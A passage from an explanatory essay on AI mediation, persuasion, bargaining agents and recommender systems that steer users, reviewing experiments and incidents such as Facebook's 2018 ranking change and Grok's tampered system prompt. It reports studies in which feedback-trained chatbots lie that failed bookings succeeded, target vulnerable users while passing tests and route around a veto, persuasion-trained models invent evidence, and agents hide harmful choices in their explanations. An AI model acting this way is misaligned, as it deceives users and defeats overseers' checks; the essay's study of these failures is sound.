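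Outside raters found the software's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings showed no detectable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The article's summary still lists perceived fairness as an advantage, apparently because the raters thought the software's statements were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion.

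The criticism step appears to help. In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original in 64–68% of cases. People might simply like whatever they see last, so the researchers also compared revisions that used the criticisms with revisions that ignored them. Groups ranked the revisions that used the criticisms higher.

Tessler and colleagues then asked whether the groups were less divided afterwards. The larger side's lead over the smaller side grew by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five split three to two, one person switching to the larger side raises its lead from 20 points to 60, so the average change is what would result if this happened in one group out of five and the other four stayed the same.

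Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge, so exposure to other views alone does not explain the effect of the statements. But an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the software's. The benefit may therefore come from having a mediator who hears everyone privately and proposes a text. In that case, AI would mainly make mediation faster and cheaper, since it writes in seconds what took people several minutes.

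The researchers also checked whether the software gave minority opinions too little weight. In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29% of the members, and the first statements gave their opinions the same weight. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36%. But people's own views shifted towards the majority on balance, with the majority growing in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%.

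Most of the 5,734 participants came from an online panel, and only a group of 200 was representative of the United Kingdom, though *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes them all as representative. Those 200 took part in a "virtual citizens' assembly" of three weekly one-hour sessions on nine questions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies normally hear. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. There were weaker shifts on three other questions, and views on Brexit did not change.

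The software did not write more statements favouring the side people moved towards, which is some evidence that its own slant didn't cause the shifts. But every group in the assembly used the software, so the experiment can't show how far the same people would have moved after three hours with a human mediator.

### From a shared statement to shared action

Participants in these experiments gave up nothing by endorsing a statement and were not bound by it. Suppose Amina, her neighbours and the council's accountant used the Habermas Machine to discuss whether to close the clinic. They could all sincerely endorse a statement that residents need good local care and that the council must live within its means. The council would still have to close the clinic or find the money elsewhere.

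There is some direct evidence that statements that represent people well can be hard to act on. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users by writing and ranking candidate statements. The researchers compared ten ways of producing a single statement on each of ten questions. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents' users and rated how easily a policymaker could act on it, from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). The site's own method represented users best, but the two judges rated its practicality at only 2.2 and 1.5. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

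Low and colleagues conclude that a statement which names an actor or a deadline will lose some supporters. This is plausible, but ratings from the two software judges differed widely on how much support is lost. The specific statement represented users better than a plain summary did in only 26% of clear comparisons according to one judge, but in 87% according to the other, close to the 93% that the second judge gave the site's own method. Ratings from real people would be better evidence than more ratings from software.

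Parties with opposed interests may also behave differently from paid volunteers. Because the revised statements gave extra weight to the minority, an organised lobby could have its members object strongly in step 5 to shift the text towards their position. Tessler and colleagues say that users must be willing to contribute in good faith. Their participants had little reason to act in bad faith, since no law or budget depended on the result.

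Mediation of this kind could still help people coordinate in a way that separate feeds don't, because everyone in the group receives the same winning statement and knows that the others receive it too. In the earlier example, four willing neighbours stayed at home because each knew only about some of the others. A mediator could have told all four that all were willing. Participants would have to submit commitments ("I will come if two others do") instead of the opinions they give the Habermas Machine. The software would be easy to change in this way, but the experiments did not test it.

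*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises three critiques from 2025 that object to the aim itself. Volpe argues that software built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, since he treated consensus as a precondition of discourse and not as its goal. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, target and voting method already contains a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández see such software as a technical fix that takes the politics out of political disputes.

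Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view, since people can endorse it as a fair record of their remaining disagreements. This partly answers Volpe, but a statement that records disagreement is less useful as a basis for action.

Another objection is that people who deliberate through AI may not build the relationships they would form by meeting. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation, and Tessler and colleagues concede that their method may lose it. This could be a serious loss for political coordination, because neighbours who argue in person also learn who is reliable and who has useful resources, such as a van.

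An independent replication with human groups would help, but none seems to have appeared. The team wrote in a follow-up essay that there has been relatively little empirical work on how well such systems perform. It is also uncertain who would take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics stayed away, any common ground the AI found would not reflect their views.

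### Softer words and suggested replies

AI can also help in a more modest way, by suggesting wording while people hold the conversation themselves. *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (Argyle et al., 2023) reports an October 2022 experiment in which 1,574 people discussed gun control online. In randomly chosen conversations, a language model offered one of the two people up to four chances to rephrase a message before sending it. People accepted the new wording two-thirds of the time. Participants reported better conversations, and their policy views did not shift systematically.

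Some conversations ended before the fourth suggestion, so part of the treated group received less help than the researchers intended, which would tend to make the measured effect too small. The more important limit is that two people who discuss guns politely still want different laws. Rephrasing can remove an obstacle to agreement when both sides would gain from one, such as two unions that distrust each other but want the same employer to give way. It helps much less when one side's gain is the other's loss.

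*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) claims that AI help with wording can also affect who talks to whom, by making people less likely to cluster with those who agree with them. In the experiment, people discussed controversial topics in small groups over several rounds while a language model suggested messages. One version tailored its suggestions to the individual, and another also took the rest of the group into account. With the second version, communication stayed positive even in groups with mixed opinions.

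The effect, if it is real, seems to arise in the group as a whole. People who used more of the suggestions did not end up among more varied people than those who used fewer. This would make the effect hard for a user to notice, and it would mean a company could change the shape of a network through its suggested replies without recommending any contacts.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which American Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue they cared about with a chatbot. The chatbot either represented their own party and disagreed with them, or represented the other party and agreed with them. Challenging their expectations in this way reduced polarization. It is unclear whether the reduction would last after they met real members of the other party, who may be less agreeable than the chatbot.

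Readers of assisted writing may also misjudge the person behind it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) treats this as a distortion separate from any change in the text. If a tenants' group and a landlord both send polished, moderate messages, each may wrongly conclude that the other is close to settling.

### Writing assistants with opinions

Argyle's assistant was meant to change only tone. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied an assistant configured to argue one side. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, some alone and others with the assistant. Those who used the assistant favored its side more in their posts, according to 500 independent judges, and in a later survey of their own views on social media.

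The survey result matters more than the posts, because a person can accept a suggested sentence out of laziness without agreeing with it, but these writers also reported different opinions afterward. They answered the survey right after writing, on a subject where many people have no firm view, so the experiment doesn't show how long the change lasted or whether it would happen with abortion or taxes.

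*Reactive Writers* (2026) examines how AI suggestions influence people by introducing new ideas as they write. It cites evidence that opinionated models shift users' views on a range of social issues, often without their knowledge. Writers can still accept, reject or edit every sentence, but the software determines which idea they consider next, so its influence resembles agenda-setting more than persuasion.

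*IssueBench* (2025) measures whether ordinary assistants are slanted, which is a separate question from whether a slant would influence users. It combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates taken from real requests for writing help, giving about 2.49 million prompts. On a subset of 20 issues, all the models tested were closer to the opinions of Democratic voters in the United States than to those of Republican voters.

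That looks like unintended steering, since it could have arisen without any developer intending it. The same mechanism would work equally well for deliberate misuse, and a user who sees one suggested sentence couldn't tell which it was. Someone who sends thousands of prompts to several models can, which is a reason for outside testing. A shared slant could also affect coordination by bringing the drafts of opposed groups closer together, making a dispute look nearer to settlement than it is.

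### Persuasion

Persuasion studies measure the effect of AI that openly argues a case. Hackenburg and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025) found that supplying information was the most effective strategy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems using that strategy with people in 18,978 text conversations. On British policy questions, AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a further test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and talking to AI increased donations by over three times as much as talking to canvassers did.

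The AI's advantage came from the volume of claims it made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and only tied with the best debaters. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who spent 14 minutes on a stranger's argument, in private and in writing, and heard from one persuader at a time. In real disputes, both sides have access to the same software, and people often listen to friends first. No participant's decision depended on what others would do. The experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about changing someone's mind briefly, but little about getting 10,000 people to gather in a public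 square.

### Agents that bargain for people

The most ambitious proposal is for AI agents to negotiate directly with one another on their users' behalf. It is called Coasean bargaining, after the economist Ronald Coase. If bargaining took no time or money, people who suffer from an activity and people who profit from it could always strike a deal that left both better off. In practice, finding the other parties, haggling and enforcing the deal take too much of both. Krier suggests in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that agents could reduce this burden enough for whole societies to bargain this way. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funding agency ARIA, likewise imagines agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate and verify agreements for people.

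Agents that bargain on people's behalf could make deals possible that would otherwise take too much time. Suppose it costs £60,000 to keep Amina's clinic open for another year, and each of 5,000 households would pay up to £20 for it. An equal share is £12. But if reading proposals, haggling and paying also take up £10 worth of each household's time, the total is £22 and the clinic closes, although it is worth £100,000 to the town. If agents do this work for a few pence, the clinic stays open.

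Yet making negotiation easier doesn't reduce the reward for bluffing, which could wreck this bargain. If an agent acting in its household's interest claims that the clinic is worth nothing to the household, and the others still pay, the household saves £12 and still gets the clinic. Since nobody will pay more than £20, at least 3,000 households must contribute, so the plan fails if more than 2,000 agents make the same claim. The town could decide that nobody pays unless everybody does, but then one refusal blocks the plan.

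The tests so far involve much easier bargains. *Project Deal* (2026) describes one that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran with 69 of its own employees. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents with $100 each then traded without human involvement and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

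People generally rated the deals as fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But the participants were colleagues trading spare possessions with money from their employer. Almost any sale left both sides better off, and anyone who disliked an offer could walk away, which a town can't do in a dispute over its only clinic.

Delegating to an AI may work better than taking its advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three-person bargaining games with an AI adviser, a coach that commented on their plans, or a delegate that acted for them. They preferred the adviser, but the players did best overall with the delegate, because people with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored good proposals.

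Results also depend on the agents' style. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o could gain as much as people did, but tended to make generous offers that others would accept. An opponent who knows this can hold out for more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studies bargaining between firms and suppliers, notes that automation spreads both gains and systematic errors across many transactions. Unlike a single weak human negotiator, a popular agent with a weakness could get worse terms for a whole class of users in every deal.

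### Whether agents represent their users

An agent in a political dispute has to know what its user wants, which is harder than knowing that a buyer wants a low price. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices gave away books through agents that had chatted with them for five minutes about their taste. The researchers asked each person to rank ten books and compared this with the agent's ranking. The agent agreed with its user about which of two books was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for so short a chat, which is fair for choosing novels, but that level of agreement would be a poor basis for a vote.

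The agents on Habermolt had more information to work from, including a written memory of each user's views, but the opinions they wrote still tended to sound alike. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions that agents wrote from memory scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. There were only 33 interview-based opinions, and people who sit through an interview may hold more distinctive views, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But longer memories didn't make the opinions more distinctive, which suggests that the opinions reflected the model's tendencies in place of the user's.

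Users could edit their agents' opinions at any time, and a weekly email pointed them to the one most likely to misrepresent them. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, eight revised one. Some of the others were presumably content with the opinions, but nobody knows how many had read them. Correcting an agent's memory doesn't change its past contributions to similar questions.

Agents that stand in for people may also agree too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and gave each participant's starting answer to an AI agent. The agent groups reached full consensus about 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, depending on the type of model, and their consensus was unrelated to whether the answer was right. These figures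 won't transfer directly to political disputes, which may have no correct solution. But about a fifth of the people never posted, while the agents almost always did. This difference matters to someone organising a strike or a ceasefire, who needs to know about silent dissenters.

### Who builds the negotiators

The strongest objection to letting agents bargain is that the terms would depend on who supplies the agents. *The Coasean Singularity?* accepts that agents could greatly reduce transaction costs, but notes that firms will design and profit from them, and that much depends on whether an agent works within one platform or across several.

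Project Deal included a hidden test of how much the choice of model matters. Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two runs it gave some people a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. People rated the fairness of both models' deals almost identically. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed run and the weaker model in the other, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

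In Anthropic's Project Swap, telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to the price after accounting for the asking prices people had set. The choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Imas and colleagues (2025), cited in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that results still varied substantially with the person an agent represented, so users do have some influence. But a resident who wants a better deal over the clinic may gain more by paying for a better agent than by explaining the case more carefully.

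Suppliers could also influence the outcome deliberately. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides have equal access to the best persuasive AI, its developers can give one side an advantage by deciding which positions it will argue for. Similarly, an agent that will draft a notice of a rent increase but not a call for a rent strike gives landlords an advantage over tenants. Having several suppliers would help against a bias that one company chose, though perhaps less against habits that all models share. On Habermolt, some users ran their agents elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, but those agents' opinions were as similar to one another as those of the site's own agents.

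Users can check how well their agent reflects their preferences by ranking ten options, asking the agent to do the same and counting the disagreements. It is much harder to find out whether the agent bargains badly. Anthropic could see the price gap because it sold the same broken bicycle in two versions of the market, for $65 through one model and $38 through the other. A town negotiates over its clinic only once, so it can't compare its deal with the one a different agent would have struck.

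## Tests and records of unintended steering

In most experiments so far, researchers chose which way a system would steer people. Training can also produce steering that nobody chose. Training a system to increase a number, such as clicks, reinforces whatever behaviour increases it, and changing people sometimes increases it more than serving them does.

### Why changing people can pay

Suppose a feed shows Ben one post a day for two days and scores a point for each click. Today he would click on local news with probability 0.5 and on a political quarrel with probability 0.3. Seeing local news doesn't change his tastes, but seeing a quarrel today would raise the probability that he clicks on another one tomorrow to 0.8.

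Showing Ben local news on both days brings an average of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 clicks, while showing him quarrels brings 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. A system trained only on today's click picks local news, but one trained on the two-day total picks quarrels, even though Ben likes them less. This is because seeing quarrels today makes him more likely to click on them tomorrow. Over ten days, local news brings 5.0 clicks and quarrels bring 7.5.

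The result depends on how much the future counts. If training values tomorrow's click at a fraction g of today's, quarrels win when

0.3 + 0.8g > 0.5 + 0.5g

which is true when g is above two thirds. The software needs no concept of Ben's taste for this to happen. It only has to try different posts on many users and find that those who saw quarrels early clicked more later. Engineers call this kind of training by trial and error reinforcement learning.

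A system can also change people's tastes without having an incentive to do so. If Ben already clicked on quarrels with probability 0.55, a system trained only to get today's click would also show him quarrels, and his taste would change as a side effect. Training on shorter-term results removes the incentive but not this side effect.

A system can improve its average accuracy by changing which users stay. Suppose a news site has 100 partisans and 100 moderates, and its software predicts the partisans' clicks correctly 90% of the time and the moderates' clicks 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is 75%. If inflammatory articles drive the moderates away, the average rises to 90%, although the software is no better at predicting any individual's clicks.

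### An incentive that engineers can uncover by accident

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a system designed to ignore the future might still learn to give up reward now for more later. In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chooses to "cooperate" or "defect". Defecting adds half a point to its reward now but takes away a full point in the next round. A program trained only on its present reward should defect every time, and simple learning programs almost always did.

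The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many copies of the program side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores at selection, so they multiplied. With large populations, the programs often cooperated even though each one still trained only on its present reward. Cooperation here stands for any sacrifice that brings a later gain, including harmful ones such as showing Ben a quarrel.

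Krueger and colleagues also simulated a simple news site. Seeing an article always increased a simulated user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Adding selection made the software's predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Because the researchers set the rules for how users changed, the simulation can't be used to estimate how much real news sites change their readers. It does suggest that selection can add to the change, at least for software that predicts well. At accuracies below 60%, selection was associated with less change than ordinary training.

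Companies may do something similar without population-based training. If a company tries several versions of its feed and keeps the one with the most clicks after a month, it selects for effects that take a month to appear, even if each version trains only on the next click.

The proposed remedy was to rotate programs among copies of the environment, so that no program benefits from its own earlier actions. This mostly worked in the abstract tests but not on the toy news site. An operator could still notice the problem by comparing training with and without selection, and fix it by dropping selection. The problem is therefore bad training design rather than a loss of control, but engineers would have to know that a technical change such as adding selection could affect their users.

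### Recommenders that move tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated something closer to Ben's feed. The simulated users start with similar tastes. Users with certain other tastes choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage, so a recommender gains by moving people towards those tastes. The researchers scored users' choices against three sets of tastes: those they had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

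| Recommender trained on | Score by current tastes (engagement) | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement, with a penalty for moving tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Training the recommender on long-run engagement raised engagement by 31% compared with training it on immediate engagement. But users' eventual choices had slightly negative value by the standards they started with. The recommender trained on immediate engagement shifted tastes in the same direction, though less, which is the side effect described above.

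The penalty corrected most of this but reduced engagement by 30% compared with the unpenalised long-run system. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising would be unlikely to agree.

An operator could also have noticed the problem before launch. The researchers trained a model on records of users' past choices and used it to forecast how each recommender would change users' tastes. The model ranked the penalised and unpenalised long-run systems correctly, but it overestimated the unpenalised system's score by original tastes, giving 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. The forecast relies on assumptions about how people choose between posts, which would be harder to get right outside a simulation.

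The penalty also requires someone to decide which changes of taste are acceptable. People develop new interests for good reasons, and a feed that held Ben to his tastes from four years ago would be steering him too. Users can resist to some extent, but only if they suspect that they are drifting. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to limit how far their opinions drift, and cites surveys suggesting that real users make such strategic choices.

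### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A chatbot can gain approval by influencing a user within a single conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked for a ticket and the booking tool failed with an error the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about errors. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded or questioned whether the trip was a good idea.

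In another setting, users told the chatbot about harmful desires, such as taking drugs, and some of them rewarded it for encouraging them. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. An inspector who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of missing every susceptible user. The chatbot also scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

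The attempted fixes worked poorly. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the test scores. Having another model veto bad conversations stopped the false booking confirmations, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

Of the results in this section, these most closely resemble loss of control, in which nobody responsible can notice and correct a system without unacceptable losses. The faulty system passed its tests, and the fault returned in another form after a repair. But the researchers found the fault by examining the kinds of conversations used in training. A company could do the same, though outsiders could not, and could also stop training on users' ratings. The cause was therefore a poor objective that happened to be hard to patch.

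The experiment had no real users. Training over longer conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about slow changes in taste like Ben's.

### Competing for an audience

Williams and colleagues studied a single chatbot talking with its user. In politics and business, several systems may compete for the same audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) showed two versions of a message to 20 simulated people and trained language models on the version that won more approval. The messages were sales pitches, election statements or social media posts about news articles.

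On social media, the trained version of the Chinese model Qwen won 57.5% of contests against the untrained version, while the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. El and Zou report this as a 188.6% increase, which amounts to about three extra posts in every hundred. Some of the distortions were small, such as giving a death toll of 80 where the article said at least 78.

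With the same training method, disinformation in posts by Meta's model Llama instead fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Llama's rate before training was higher than Qwen's rate after training. In the other nine combinations of model and harm that El and Zou measured, training increased the harm. People also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but El and Zou did not test the political or social media messages on people.

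An operator could notice these changes with the same checks the researchers used, but competition might discourage it from correcting them. If a campaign would lose part of its audience to a rival by retraining its model to be more truthful, both may keep their less truthful models, even though both would accept a rule that bound them equally.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to reduce the misalignment that can arise when models are trained to persuade. They had language models act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and rewarded them for increasing a simulated juror's belief in guilt. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the claims it didn't support. When the juror was hard to convince, these invented claims rose from about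 one per case to more than six.

Some of these inventions were mistakes rather than lies. When the researchers asked the models to judge their own claims, the models labelled some inventions as true, and they became worse at identifying the same inventions as false as training went on. Asking a system whether it is being honest may therefore reveal less once training has made it dishonest.

Combining guidance on acceptable tactics, training on honest examples and penalties for misconduct worked better than any one alone. Teaching models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. The effect could therefore be at least partly corrected in a courtroom with a fixed list of evidence. An argument about a clinic has no such list, so penalties would be much harder to apply.

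Models can also behave badly under competitive pressure without further training. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which language models chose memes to post and earned points when the memes were popular. When the models' survival in the market depended on their earnings, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by 15 percentage points on average. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rose from 39% to 61%.

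The models chose harmful memes from the first round without being told to, and in tournaments the less harmful agents finished higher overall. So the models' choices apparently reflected an assumption that offensive content does well, rather than a strategy learned from the market.

The models' explanations were a poor way to notice that they were choosing harmful memes. The models called 81 of 92 memes harmful when judging them in isolation, but mentioned harm for only 49 of the same memes in the market. A separate small model trained to check each decision did better, with 97.5% accuracy in the simulation and 78% on an outside collection of hateful memes. An operator could use such a checker to notice the behaviour and block posts. But removing harmful memes after the agents had posted them didn't deter the agents from choosing more.

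### Where flattery comes from

A similar fault appeared in a released product, the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites OpenAI's account, which attributed the fault to giving too much weight to short-term signals of what users liked. The paper argues that imperfect human ratings can reward agreement over accuracy, so training on them amplifies sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is wrong.

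*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes that users' preferences are the main source of sycophancy. It examined every saved stage of models whose training is fully public and found that sycophancy arose mainly before preference training, while the models learned from general text and from examples that developers had selected. The two findings may be compatible, since later training can amplify an existing tendency. But if this paper is right, a company that stopped using ratings would still have a flattering chatbot. Its finding also places more responsibility on developers, who, the paper notes, tend to benefit when flattery increases use.

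OpenAI could withdraw the flattering model, so this was not a loss of control. But withdrawing it doesn't show which part of the training was at fault, and without knowing this, the company is less able to prevent another case.

### What Twitter's ranking promoted

The best evidence on feeds comes from comparing what a ranking shows people with what they would have seen without it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), an audit by Milli and colleagues, compared the first ten posts in Twitter's engagement-based feed with the first ten in a chronological one. The paper lists the 25 accounts that gained most from the ranking and the 25 that lost most.

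Most of the accounts that appeared less often in the engagement-based feed were news organisations. Reuters appeared 518 fewer times, the New York Times 394 fewer and Fox News 198 fewer. Those that appeared more often included partisan commentators from the left and the right, and accounts that post funny or striking videos. The X experiment later found a similar drop for news organisations.

Elon Musk's account gained the most, with 1,236 extra appearances, compared with 144 for the next account. He owned the company by then, so this figure is poor evidence of unintended steering. He was also one of the most popular people on the platform, and the count alone can't show whether his gain came from popularity or special treatment. The gains for commentators on opposite sides are easier to attribute to ranking by engagement, since an owner with a political aim would presumably have promoted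 only one side.

These counts don't show that the ranking changed anyone's taste. Twitter could have made the same comparison from its own records, and it already had a chronological feed to offer instead. If Twitter considered the result a fault, it could correct it by changing what the ranking optimized for.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The fullest record of a company discovering such an effect is about Facebook. In late 2017, its users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less, according to internal documents described by Rachel Metz of CNN Business. Facebook responded with a new ranking score called "meaningful social interactions", which gave points for likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took into account the relationship between the people involved.

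Mark Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018 as a new goal for the company. Posts from friends and family would become more prominent, and those from publishers and brands less so (Fortune, 2018). This could have helped someone like Amina, whose neighbours might reply to an invitation to her meeting, but quarrels attract comments too.

Later that year, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that a post that had people arguing about race had spread while news videos and articles about animals struggled. The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained internal documents that quoted the email. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for its audience, so Peretti had an interest in reversing the change.

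Facebook's own researchers raised similar concerns in memos, according to Columbia Journalism Review. They wrote that the feed was becoming "an angrier place" and found that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage and sensationalism. A 2019 internal report recorded complaints from parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India that the change had pushed them to be more negative, according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*. The field experiments changed only scattered users' feeds, so they could not have detected how publishers and parties reacted.

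The researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They proposed fixes, such as limiting the spread of posts that didn't originate with a user's friends or accounts the user followed. Newser reports that Zuckerberg broadly resisted the fixes because he feared people would engage less with Facebook.

Facebook defended the change, saying it was meant to improve people's experience by favouring posts that inspire interaction, and that partisan divisions have a longer history (Fox Business, *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). The point about history is fair, since American politics was already hostile before 2018 and the leaked memos are not a controlled comparison between countries or years.

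Outside evidence is suggestive at best. A study of local party pages in the United States found that total shares of Republican posts had doubled relative to Democratic ones by the first half of 2019, although Democrats posted more often. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, the researchers thought it "seems possible" that Facebook's ranking was responsible but found it difficult to be sure. The shift came towards the end of 2018, months after Facebook announced the algorithm change, so other causes could explain it.

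Facebook did not lose control of its ranking, since its staff noticed the effect, proposed fixes and took them to the person who could approve them. The steering was probably unintended at first, because nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone at Facebook wanted an angrier feed. It moved towards misuse once the company's leaders knew about the effect and kept the ranking largely because it served the company.

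### What nobody has observed

No published evidence establishes that a feed or chatbot in public use has learned to change its users' tastes because doing so increases their later engagement. The Twitter and Facebook records don't require that explanation, since a ranking trained only on the next click or comment could have promoted the same posts and given politicians the same reason to imitate them.

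These records also contain no mediating system that its operators seriously tried to correct but could not. The repairs that failed were in simulations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that AI agents under test at OpenAI exchanged messages on an unapproved board in July 2026, but those agents were not mediating communication between people.

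None of the tests measured whether unintended steering made people less able to act together. A feed could make people angrier without keeping them away from meetings, and the anger might even lead more of them to attend.

The lack of observations is only moderately reassuring, because the companies hold most of the data that could reveal a problem. A company could randomly assign some users to a feed trained on the next click and others to a feed trained on engagement over a year. It could then move both groups to the same chronological feed, with the same accounts in it, and compare what they click on. If the second group's tastes had moved further towards whatever is easiest to supply, Ben's two days would have a real-life counterpart. No company appears to have published such a comparison.

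## Records of owners, governments and outsiders steering deliberately

Nobody at Facebook seems to have ordered an angrier feed. In other cases somebody did order steering, or critics believe somebody did. An order shows only an attempt, and what people then saw, believed or did must be measured separately.

### Grok's unrequested politics

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and users of X can question it in public replies. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it raised claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics.

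The next day, xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives with each question. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called it an "unauthorized modification" and said it had reversed it. The change bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

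xAI admitted that the instruction existed, so there is little doubt that someone tried to steer Grok, but it is much less clear who wanted this. SpaceDaily notes that Musk, who was born in South Africa, had accused its leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". That gives critics a reason to suspect him, but an employee could also have acted alone, whether to please him or to embarrass him. One user received a reply from Grok saying that its creators had instructed it to address the topic. This adds little to xAI's admission, since chatbots often give confident but wrong explanations of their own behaviour.

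xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In July, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its prompt, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. Marc Faddoul, who directs the research group AI Forensics, wrote in the Taipei Times that Grok's published prompt told it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". If that line contributed to the July episode, the company had approved a general instruction and got far more than it wanted. A system prompt is a quick way to steer a chatbot, but not a precise one.

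Faddoul adds that Grok's faults all seem to match Musk's views. But there have been only a few such incidents, and people noticed them because they were offensive, so they are weak evidence of a pattern. None of these reports measured whether Grok's replies changed anyone's beliefs. The May replies may have persuaded very few people, because anyone who asked about baseball and got a lecture on genocide could easily tell that something was wrong.

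### X's ranking since Musk bought it

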